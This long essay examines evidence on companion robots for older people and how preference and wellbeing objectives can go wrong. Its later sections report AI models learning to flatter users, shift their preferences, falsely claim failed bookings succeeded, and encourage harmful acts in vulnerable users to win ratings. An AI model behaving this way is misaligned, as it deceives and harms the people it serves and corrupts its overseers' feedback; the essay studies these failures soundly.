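The programme's best-known figure, a "95% reduction in loneliness", dates from August 2023, when NYSOFA and ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, announced it in a joint press release, *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023). The figure still circulates. CBS News repeated it alongside a 97% increase in health and wellness and an 80% increase in quality of life.

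The 95% figure seems to be the share of users whose loneliness fell, not the amount by which it fell. Fortune (2023) reported that 95% of users said their loneliness had fallen. Infobae's *Nueva York apuesta a robots con inteligencia artificial para combatir la soledad* (2026) reports that 94% of participants feel less lonely, and describes the evaluations as preliminary. A large share of users can become less lonely even if the average reduction is small. If 100 users score 50 on a loneliness scale, and a few months later 95 of them score 47 and the rest still score 50, then 95% of users are less lonely but the average score has fallen by only about 6%.

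The 95% figure also depends on which users the agency counted. Small (2026), in *'She Makes Me Laugh'*, gives it for people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days. Suppose that 100 people receive the robot, 40 give up within a month, and 57 of the remaining 60 say they feel less lonely. The programme could then report a 95% success rate, although only 57% of the people who received a robot said it had helped. This example is hypothetical, but it shows why an evaluation should follow everyone who receives a robot, including those who stop using it.

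Asking users is still the right way to find out about loneliness, since loneliness is a feeling. Their replies are good evidence that many people like ElliQ and believe it helps them, but not of how lonely they would have been without it. Someone who joins the programme soon after her husband's death may be less lonely a year later anyway. People also tend to apply for help when things are at their worst, and many will improve whatever they receive. A user may also not want to sound ungrateful to an agency that has given her a free robot, particularly if she fears losing it.

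Usage figures have the advantage that the robot can log them, but they also need careful interpretation. Hoodline (2026) reports that active users interact with ElliQ about 37 times a day, for a total of about 23 minutes. The average interaction therefore lasts about 37 seconds, so many must be brief exchanges such as a greeting or a reminder. If the robot still starts about 60% of interactions, as Skuler estimated, users start only about 15 of the 37 each day.

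New York could get much better evidence without denying anyone a robot. CBS News reports a waiting list of about 300 people. If the agency drew lots to decide which half received ElliQ first, it could measure everyone's loneliness after three months and compare the two groups. With 150 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. Participants might still be tempted to please the agency, but somebody independent could ask the questions.

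### Coaching, and evidence from chatbots

ElliQ also coaches its users, for example by leading them through mindfulness exercises and seated workouts. The Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of 'empathetic' robots in care of elderly* describes a woman in Harlem who did stress-reduction exercises with it twice a day and a workout once a week. In the state's report, users said they felt less anxious, slept better and went to the emergency room less often. Researchers could check the emergency visits against hospital records.

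To find out whether robot coaching works, researchers would need to compare it both with no coaching and with a smart speaker that offers the same exercises, much as Moyle and colleagues compared the robotic seal Paro with a switched-off version. If people did equally well with the speaker, which many already own, there would be little reason to buy the robot.

A large experiment with ChatGPT offers some indirect evidence on both conversation and coaching. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss anything they liked, a daily non-personal topic or a daily personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for. This last task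 resembles an exercise that a coaching robot might lead.

Random assignment allows us to compare these versions of the chatbot. People in the voice groups were slightly less lonely than those who typed, with regression coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything (0.03), but less dependent. Loneliness was scored from 1 to 4, so these differences in loneliness are tiny.

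Even these comparisons have a weakness. People in the voice groups talked for longer, and the researchers adjusted for the time each person spent. But a person's group partly determined that time, so adjusting for it loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

Across all the groups, loneliness fell slightly over the month, and people also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain both changes. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether talking to a chatbot reduces loneliness more than not talking to one.

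People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it. The advantages of the voice versions also shrank among heavy users. But these findings are correlations, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the first five minutes. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or loneliness may have made them talk more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but a man whose marriage broke down in the second week might still become lonelier and spend longer with the chatbot because of the breakdown.

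It is uncertain how much of this applies to ElliQ. The participants were 40 on average, so an 80-year-old would have been more than three standard deviations above the mean, and nearly half had full-time jobs. They also had to start the conversations with ChatGPT themselves, whereas ElliQ greets its user when she comes into the room. Participants used ChatGPT for about 5 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user for about 28, so ElliQ's reported average of 23 minutes would be close to the top of the range. The warning about heavy use could therefore be especially relevant to ElliQ's users, or 23 minutes could be unremarkable for a retired person who is at home all day. In a further exploratory analysis, older participants were more likely to become dependent on the chatbot, which is a reason to measure dependence in trials of robots.

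### Who benefits, how long it lasts and who paid

The case that companion robots help is strongest for people with dementia in care homes, but researchers disagree about which residents gain most. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* reports a further analysis of the Brisbane residents who had Paro, in which those who were less agitated at the start engaged with it more. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* repeats the resulting advice to restrict Paro to people with low to moderate agitation. Kim and Jeon, by contrast, think that Paro sessions led by trained staff may be most appropriate in units where agitation is common. They also cite a Norwegian trial in which quality of life improved only among residents with severe dementia.

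These findings may be compatible, since the Brisbane analysis examined engagement and the Norwegian one examined quality of life. Neither finding is firm. The Brisbane analysis looked only at residents who had Paro, and calmer people may engage more with anything. The Norwegian benefit appeared in a subgroup after the overall result was not significant. Until there is better evidence, staff can try Paro with a resident and take it away if it upsets her.

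There is much less evidence about people who live at home. Only two of the 34 trials that Kim and Jeon reviewed took place in people's homes or the community, and those two reported smaller and less consistent effects. One possible reason is that care homes have staff who can schedule sessions and help residents with the robot, while people who live alone have to manage it themselves.

Little is known about whether any benefit lasts. Most of the trials measured outcomes as soon as the sessions ended, at 16 weeks or earlier, though in the Norwegian trial agitation was still lower at a later follow-up. The New York figures give some reason to doubt that ElliQ's appeal fades within a few weeks, as it might if people simply enjoyed having something new. Fortune reported 33.6 interactions a day in 2023, and the figure is now 41. However, the average may include many new recipients and leave out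 people who have stopped using the robot.

The studies also differ in who funded them and who supplied the data. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, a public body, funded the Brisbane trial. The ChatGPT experiment had eleven authors, four of whom worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, although the results were unflattering to the product. The ElliQ figures come from the agency that chose the robot and the company that sells it, and ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023), published by a trade body, described some of the data as unpublished. UTMB (2026), a medical university in Texas, announced in October 2026 that it was recruiting older people for its own study of ElliQ.

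## Why do stated preferences and measured wellbeing disagree, and which should count?

People may want a companion robot that doesn't measurably improve their wellbeing, and they may refuse things that apparently would. Suppose Ruth tells her robot to stop suggesting an evening walk, although her mood scores are higher on the days she goes. Her stated preference conflicts with her measured wellbeing, and what the robot should do next depends on why they conflict.

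### Five reasons for the same conflict

Ruth may have a false belief. Perhaps she thinks walking will wear out her artificial hip, although her surgeon has told her that gentle walks will help it. The robot should remind her of the surgeon's advice and ask again. If she still refuses once she has the facts, she must have some other reason.

She may instead have weakness of will, which means acting against her own better judgement. Every morning she says she wants to walk that evening, but she stays in front of the television and regrets it by bedtime. More information would not help, because she already has it. The robot could ask her one morning what she would like it to do at six o'clock, and she might want it to suggest the walk before she sits down.

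Ruth may also have come to want less because her options are poor. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences, and often illustrate them with Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If broken pavements have kept Ruth indoors for two years, she may have stopped wanting to go out. The best response is to improve her options, for example by finding a smoother route and letting her try it.

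Adaptive preferences are hard to detect because a person's satisfaction can adapt along with her wishes, so a housebound woman's life-satisfaction rating and her stated preference may agree. The idea is also easy to abuse. Disabled people often find new things to care about, and someone who is told that she only likes her life because she has got used to it cannot easily prove otherwise. If Ruth is offered a better route and is free to refuse it, nobody has to decide whether her present wishes are genuine.

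Another possibility is that Ruth cares about something besides her own wellbeing. Her husband has dementia and gets frightened when she leaves the house. She knows she would enjoy the walk, but she stays in for his sake. She has made no mistake, so the robot has nothing to correct. It could offer to ask their son to sit with him for half an hour, or it could drop the subject.

Finally, the measurements may be misleading. The robot may rate Ruth's mood from her face and mistake a squint into the evening sun for a smile. Or the scores may be accurate, but she walks only on dry days, when she is more cheerful anyway. In either case, the maker should improve the measurement, for instance by comparing dry days with and without a walk. Until then, the robot should leave Ruth alone.

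In all five cases, the robot has the same record, consisting of a refusal and some mood scores. It will nag a woman who is looking after her husband if it treats every refusal as a mistake, but if it accepts them all as final, it will leave her with a false belief about her hip.

### Choosing against one's own happiness

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, the economists Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested how often people choose an option they expect to make them less happy. They put hypothetical choices to 2,699 people in the United States: patients in a Denver waiting room, a nationally representative telephone sample and students at Cornell University. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 but allowed only 6. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would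 make them happier.

Across 13 scenarios, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. The mismatches tended to go in the same direction. In the Denver sample, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1% did the reverse. If people had simply been careless, the two figures would probably have been closer.

The gap was larger for important decisions. Among students who expected either an apple or an orange to make them happier, only 5% chose the other. When choosing between following a passion and a more practical career, 35% expected to be happier with the passion but chose the career. A robot that relies on its user's expected happiness may therefore choose well between tea and coffee but be much worse at advising her whether to take in a sick brother.

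The researchers could test some of the explanations that might apply to Ruth. They asked people to predict their happiness, so each person's choice and prediction drew on the same beliefs. A false belief about what would make them happy could not explain why the two differed. To check for weakness of will, they asked some respondents which option they would *want* themselves to choose. The answer differed from what respondents thought they would choose in 28% of cases, but considerations other than happiness still mattered when the researchers excluded those cases. They also gave 230 students the survey twice, and correcting for inconsistent answers did not change the result.

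The remaining explanation is that people care about things other than happiness. The students also rated each option on 11 other aspects of life. Of these, a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status best explained their choices after controlling for happiness. Happiness was still by far the best single predictor. Only 7% of the students thought any mismatches in their own answers were mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them.

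In a follow-up pilot, Benjamin and colleagues asked students to compare worlds with and without the political and economic freedoms that women have gained in recent decades. Some students chose the world in which they expected to be less happy, and most of them chose the world with the freedoms. María, who refused the robot that would send alerts to her son, might similarly choose her independence even if she expected to be happier with the robot.

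These findings do not show which answer should count. Economists often define what is good for people by what people choose, so they may conclude that happiness surveys leave something out. Psychologists often define it by how happy people feel, and some regard the mismatches as mistaken choices. Benjamin and colleagues do not take sides. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, a later article about their research, asks whether scientists are misinterpreting what people want.

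It is also uncertain how well the results apply to users of care robots. The median ages in the three samples were 47, 49 and 21, and nobody had to live with the job they picked. The average gap between choice and expected happiness was about a third smaller when separate groups answered the two questions than when the same people answered both, so some people may have given two different answers because they thought the researchers expected them to.

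### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Robots can also infer preferences from behaviour. In *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025), people ranked examples of a robot's movements, and software used the rankings to estimate how much each person valued different features of the movement. The software assumed that people choose according to this formula:

probability of picking an option = e^(value of that option) ÷ sum of e^(value of each option on offer)

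An option that is one unit better than its only rival would be picked about 73% of the time. Under the formula, people occasionally make mistakes but are more likely to pick what they value more. This seems reasonable for the tasks in the study, such as choosing how a robot arm should hand over an object. It would fail if Ruth watched television instead of taking a walk on 73% of evenings and regretted it each time. Her mistakes would all favour television, so the software would infer that television was worth one unit more to her than a walk.

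Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, when she hopes he will take it away. The paper models a user of an online platform as two selves. The impulsive self continues whenever the last item appealed to it. The reflective self thinks ahead. It decides whether to visit the platform, and whether to stay when the impulsive self is not interested.

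The same model can describe conversations with a companion robot. Let v be the average value of an exchange to the reflective self, and W the value of whatever else she could do with the time. After each exchange, there is a probability q that the reflective self still has something to gain from another. Once it has had enough, there is a probability p each time that the impulsive self continues anyway. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". If she starts a conversation, then on average:

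number of exchanges = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the exchanges she wanted on reflection. The second covers the ones she drifted into, which lengthen the conversation and take up time she would rather have spent on something else. The table compares four versions of a robot for a user with v = 2 and W = 1 (the numbers are invented).

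| Version of the robot | q | p | Exchanges | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More worthwhile conversation | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish conversation | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Extremely moreish conversation | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the changes increase the conversation from 5 exchanges to 8, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. A maker who can only see how long people talk cannot tell them apart. With the extremely moreish robot, she would have 14 exchanges on average and lose 4 units of benefit, so her reflective self decides never to start. The maker would see engagement rise and then suddenly collapse.

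Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. The maker in their model wants to make users happy but wrongly takes longer sessions as evidence that it has succeeded. They also show that moreishness can be harmless or even useful, up to a point, when the more moreish content is also more valuable.

Their model is about online platforms, where the user's reflective self protects her by deciding whether to visit. A companion robot could be worse in this respect, because one like ElliQ often speaks first and can begin a conversation before she has made any such decision.

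The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. This fits the example of the crisps, but a man who disapproves of idleness may regret an hour of joking with his robot even though it did him good. Makers could learn more by occasionally asking users whether they were glad of the previous day's conversations. Even a few answers could help distinguish worthwhile conversations from those that were just hard to stop.

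### Wanting a companion that brings no measurable benefit

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested experimentally whether people can come to want an AI companion that does not benefit them. Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction people may want something more and more while liking it less.

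The study used a chatbot, not a robot. The researchers altered its internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version was warm, made jokes, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in a continuing relationship, while the least was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions. Each person talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. People were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation.

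At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People who used the relationship-seeking versions were also sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points on average) and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (by about 6 points). People rated the cold versions just as helpful.

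Mood improved slightly more after conversations with the relationship-seeking chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not lead to better mental health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into one score, and questionnaires on loneliness and social contact into another. Relationship-seeking had an estimated effect of zero on the first score, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The interval for the second score was −0.02 to 0.10. The study was therefore large enough to rule out all but very small average effects over four weeks. Most of the robot trials were too small to do this.

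People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). They did about as well as people who had only one conversation, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm. But this second comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence.

The evidence that participants came to want the chatbot more is weaker than the evidence that it did not benefit them. Sadness at the end of a conversation is an imperfect measure of wanting, because people may feel sad about something ending without craving it. The sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that giving people a relationship-seeking version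 instead of a cold one would lead to one more person fitting this pattern for every 23 people, or for every 11 if they also discussed emotional topics.

A moderately relationship-seeking chatbot produced the most attachment, because the most intense version put people off. A companion robot maker who adjusted the robot's warmth to get the best ratings after a first meeting would probably choose a level close to the one that creates the most attachment.

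The experiment does not show why people wanted more of the chatbot. They may have wrongly expected it to help them, found it hard to resist, or valued its company for reasons the questionnaires did not cover. The participants were a cross-section of British adults, so an isolated 85-year-old might benefit more or become more attached than they did.

### Control over the robot

People who use physically assistive robots sometimes prefer a version that performs worse because it gives them more control. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied this with 24 participants, who used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards objects. "Sense of agency" is the feeling that one's own actions are causing what happens. The system blended the person's command with an automated one:

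movement = α × automated command + (1 − α) × person's command

The person alone chose the arm's direction when α was 0, and the software alone chose it when α was 1, although the arm still moved only while the person was using the joystick. The researchers tried five levels of α without telling participants which was in use, and asked them questions such as whether the arm had moved "as if it was obeying my will".

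More automation produced shorter paths but a weaker sense of agency. Across all the trials, people's agency scores rose with path length (a correlation of 0.52). But in some highly automated trials, the path was close to the shortest and agency scores stayed above the middle of the scale.

Participants then set the level of automation themselves with a dial. In about 54% of trials they kept it at or near 0.5, in 20% they chose nearly full automation, and in 5% they chose none. The dial started at 0.5, which the researchers think may have influenced the result, so these figures are weak evidence that most people want an even split. The researchers also told participants that speed did not matter, and a person who is hungry and tired might well choose more help.

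More than four-fifths of the participants were 30 or younger, and Collier and colleagues warn that the findings do not transfer directly to disabled users. But they cite earlier research in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks. Full automation took much less effort, but average satisfaction was higher with manual control. In another study they cite, people with mobility impairments tended to prefer feeding robots that required more effort and gave them more control.

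Who controls the automation may matter more than how much of it there is. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine having four versions of the household robot Stretch and rate their sense of agency on a five-point scale. The researchers' statistical model gives the following differences from a robot that the user steers herself:

| Version | Difference in sense of agency |
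|---|---|
| Automated, but taught by the user | −0.87 |
| Automated and programmed by the manufacturer | −1.88 |
| Steered remotely by a professional | −2.00 |

The participants felt that a robot they had personally taught would preserve much of their agency, even though it acted on its own. They thought a robot steered by a stranger would take away as much agency as a fully automated one. This is discouraging for products such as NEO, whose maker plans to have employees steer it through harder chores. Participants also wanted more control when the stakes were high, such as when a robot was preparing a snack for a child with allergies. But the robots were imaginary, and all the participants were between 18 and 34.

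The studies of control suggest that the user's preference may not conflict with her wellbeing. A person who insists on steering her own spoon does worse on measures of speed and spilled soup. But Yang and colleagues cite research that links a greater sense of control to better physical and mental health in older people. If that link is causal, steering the spoon may be good for her in a way that those measures miss. She may also value control for its own sake, as the students did when they chose options that gave them more control over their lives.

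### Should preferences decide?

One reason to follow Ruth's stated preference is that she knows things about her life that the robot does not. She knows that her husband panics when she goes out, which her mood scores don't show. She also doesn't need to infer her own feelings from her face. Many people would say that she should decide even if the robot's estimate were correct, because it is her life.

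People have conflicting preferences. Ruth wants to walk when asked in the morning and wants to stay in when asked in the evening. The robot could ask her which preference to follow, and let her change her answer, rather than guess which one she would endorse on reflection.

Preferences that the robot has helped to create are harder to deal with. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made people want AI companionship more. As with the craving for Parfit's drug, satisfying a wish that the robot produced is poor evidence that it has helped its user.

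Someone who thinks stated preferences should count must decide how to treat desires that the robot produced. Excluding all of them would rule out too much, since a woman who discovers chess through her robot may love it for the rest of her life. One way to separate a new interest in chess from a new dependence on the robot is to ask whether she would still welcome the desire if she understood how the robot had produced it. This test seems sensible, though it would be difficult to apply to someone with dementia.

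Adaptive preferences raise a different worry. Ruth has stopped asking to go out, so a robot that only follows instructions would never mention the smoother route. The defender can reply that offering an option is compatible with respecting her preferences, provided she can turn it down and tell the robot to stop offering it.

### Should wellbeing decide?

The opposite view is that people usually want things because they expect them to make life better. If Ruth refuses walks to protect her hip, and walking would help it, then obeying her defeats the purpose of her instruction. The chatbot experiment adds a second reason for this view, because people can feel drawn to a product that has no detectable effect on their wellbeing.

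Benjamin and colleagues' findings are the main evidence against this view. People sometimes knowingly give up happiness for their families or for a sense of purpose, and few of them think this is a mistake. A robot that pursued only their happiness would work against some of the decisions they care about most.

Someone who thinks measured wellbeing should take priority could add purpose, control and family to the measure, much as objective list theorists do. This would help, but perhaps not much. The students' expected happiness accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices, and adding all 11 other aspects raised this only to 41%. Some of the remaining variation must be noise in the answers, and the extra aspects added more for the biggest decisions. Still, a robot relying on a questionnaire with a dozen items would be unable to predict much of what people choose.

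Wellbeing also can't be defined too broadly. Ruth's care for her husband may be part of what makes her own life go well, but it may also be a real sacrifice. If everything she chooses counts as good for her, her wellbeing can never conflict with her preferences, and a robot that pursues it will do whatever she says.

The two views disagree less when the user has not expressed a preference. If Ruth has not said how she would like to spend the evening, her mood scores are a reasonable basis for a suggestion. And if she has refused walks, a drop in her mood is a good reason to ask her about it, whichever view is right.

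### Standards for the robot's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea that AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences. It challenges three common assumptions: that preferences adequately represent what people value, that rational people act to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and that a system which matches people's preferences will therefore be safe and respect their values. It proposes that each system should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system.

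Ruth would expect a human care aide to pass on the surgeon's advice, but not to follow her around the house repeating it. She would also expect him not to make himself indispensable so that she books more hours. He can meet both expectations without calculating her wellbeing, and the second would apply even if she wanted the extra hours. A similar standard could forbid a companion robot from cultivating attachment to itself, without anyone having to decide whether each user's attachment is good for her.

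One objection is that a role may contain the same conflict, because an aide should both respect his client's wishes and look after her. Roles can partly resolve this by including instructions for particular situations, such as what to do when a client refuses lunch. A robot's makers and users could agree on similar instructions, but they would still need a reason to choose one over another, and that reason would probably be based on what clients want or what is good for them.

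Companion robots pose a further difficulty because it is unsettled whether they are friends or tools. After a month, people who used the relationship-seeking chatbot saw it as more like a friend than people who used the cold version did, although participants on average still saw it as more of a tool. We hold friends and tools to different standards. A friend may tell Ruth that she is being silly about her hip, but few people would accept that from a tool.

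The negotiation could also go badly for the user. María's son, her doctor and the robot's maker might all prefer a robot that sends alerts, which would leave her outnumbered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that bring mutual benefit and limit harm despite people's different values, which would count against simply outvoting her. To protect her, the group could settle only the matters that affect all of them, such as who answers an alert at night, and leave María to decide whether the robot monitors her at all.

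## How can a robot that optimises a user's wellbeing harm that user?

Even if María, her son, her doctor and the robot's maker all agreed that the robot should pursue her wellbeing, it could still harm her. The robot would act on a measure of her wellbeing that might be wrong, and it could also change what she wants, mislead her, make her dependent or physically hurt her.

### High scores and bad results

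Arthur has quarrelled with his oldest friend. His robot scores each action by how much he smiles in the next ten minutes. The table shows three possible actions and their real benefit to him (the numbers are invented).

| Action | Smile score | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Play his favourite music | 1 | 1 |
| Arrange a visit from the friend | 2 | 5 |
| Tell him he was right and the friend doesn't deserve him | 3 | −1 |

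A measure that works for a simple robot can fail when the robot becomes able to do more. If Arthur's robot can only play music or arrange a visit, it arranges the visit, which is the best thing for him. A designer who tested it at this stage would conclude that smiles are a good measure. Then a software update lets the robot converse freely. It flatters Arthur, because flattery scores 3 on smiles and the visit scores 2, and this leaves him 6 units worse off than the visit would have. Better cameras would not help, since Arthur really does smile at the flattery.

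Many people want robots to help with social tasks such as arranging visits. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020), in *Assistive robots for the social management of health*, cite interviews in which workers with intellectual and developmental disabilities ranked help in connecting with each other among the three features they most wanted in a robot.

There is also evidence that flattery harms people in the way it harms Arthur. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading language models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. After brief conversations with flattering models, people were less willing to repair a quarrel and more convinced that they were right. They also preferred these models and trusted them more, so asking Arthur to rate his robot would not reveal the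 problem.

Warmth can reduce accuracy too. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tuning models to sound warm raised their rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. A warm robot might be more likely to agree with Arthur when he wrongly says he has taken his tablets.

One remedy is to measure results later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode that they optimise for long-term wellbeing, using outcomes such as reduced regret and progress towards the user's goals. But it is hard to tell which action caused a later result. If Arthur is more cheerful on Sunday, the reason may be Thursday's visit, a new painkiller or the weather. Smiles are much easier to learn from because they give the robot feedback every few seconds.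 A sensible compromise would be for the robot to use smiles to choose Arthur's music, but not to decide what to tell him about his friends.

Even if a maker doesn't reward its robot for making users smile, the robot may still flatter them, because the language model the maker buys may already flatter people. Researchers disagree about why models do this. In preference training, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this training increases flattery if flattering answers are overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring answers.

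But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that most of the flattery was present before preference training. They tested three small models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after it. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The two findings are compatible, since the proof only describes when preference training makes flattery worse. Robot makers therefore have reason to test for flattery in the models they buy.

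### Changing the user to raise the score

A robot can raise a user's satisfaction by giving her more of what she wants or by changing what she wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant maximises her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health and supports her bad diet, because this satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well would. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although the result would have horrified her at the start.

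Carroll and colleagues describe the problem mathematically. Let θ stand for a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let R_θ(a) be the score she would give an action a in that state. If the system counts each action at the score she gives it at the time, it maximises:

total score = R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + … + R_θₙ(aₙ)

The system's actions can change θ, and therefore the scores. In one of their examples, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates each further showing at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, two showings also total 0 but three total 100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

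Planning over a shorter period would protect Bob but cause other problems. A companion robot that breaks off a story at the most exciting moment every night may get more conversation this week but annoy its user by the end of the month. Only a robot that plans a month ahead would take the annoyance into account.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and conclude that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The table applies these objectives to a companion robot's user.

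| Whose scores count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The robot may turn her into someone easier to please |
| The user at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user at the start | The robot may hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
| The user as she would have developed without the robot | The robot gives up on helping her develop better than that |
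| The user at each moment, provided the robot does not alter how she develops | Doing nothing may be the only option left |
| The user now, ignoring the future | The robot overlooks harm that comes later |
| One version of the user, chosen by the designer | The designer may choose the wrong version |
| Every version of the user, all of whom must find the robot at least as good as no robot | A single version can veto something useful |

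A designer cannot tell from the ratings alone whether a change is good or bad. A man might rate his first physiotherapy session at −100 and, once he feels stronger, rate the later ones at +100. His scores are the same as Bob's, but most people would want a robot to encourage him. To tell the two cases apart, the designer has to consider how the change happened, for instance whether the robot told the user the truth and let him stop when he wanted to.

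*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a reference such as a human tutor. Such a limit could slow Bob's conversion, but it could also slow the physiotherapy patient's change of heart, and enforcing it would require a reliable way to measure preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that an assistant's recommendations also influence the behaviour it later learns from. For example, a robot that suggests quiz shows every evening will soon have records showing that the user likes them.

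### Learning to manipulate from ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a language model can learn to influence users harmfully without anyone intending it. The researchers repeatedly trained a small model, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rated it highly if it supported them. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them. Other users asked a chatbot to book a ticket and gave it bad ratings when they heard that the booking had failed, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

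The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sensible advice. An ordinary robot trial would probably miss this. If 2% of users became one standard deviation worse off and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. The typical trial in Kim and Jeon's review could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 or larger.

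Safeguards only partly worked. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Adding standard safety data did little to help the therapy chatbot's users, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

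When Williams and colleagues had the therapy model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its replies, but the result suggests that a robot's claim to be acting for its user's good is poor evidence that it is doing so.

These experiments used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the ratings were unrealistic. But a similar, milder problem occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it was too flattering. The company later wrote that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

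### Comfort from a false belief

A user may also feel better because she wrongly believes that her robot cares about her. Robert and Linda Sparrow gave the best-known argument against this kind of comfort in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), an article about robots in aged care. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A companion robot comforts its user largely because she believes, perhaps without admitting it to herself, that it cares about her.
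2. The robot does not care about her, so her belief is false.
3. People want others to care about them, and do not merely want to believe that others do.
4. So comfort that depends on the false belief does little or nothing to make her life go better.
5. It is wrong to set out to deceive people, even if the deception pleases them.
6. So it is wrong to give people companion robots in order to comfort them in this way.

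Critics of the first premise reply that users may only be pretending. Filmgoers cry over characters they know are invented, and a woman may likewise talk to a robotic seal while knowing it is a machine. In the Brisbane trial, residents did not show significantly more pleasure with the working Paro than with the switched-off one, so the robot's apparent affection may not have been the main source of comfort. Still, someone with dementia may forget that they are pretending.

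A hedonist would reject the fourth premise for the same reason she would accept a life on the experience machine. A more moderate reply is that real care is better but false comfort is still worth something. If nobody will visit a woman tonight, an hour with a robot may be better for her than an hour alone. The Sparrows could answer that she needs a visitor and the robot makes her lack of one easier to ignore.

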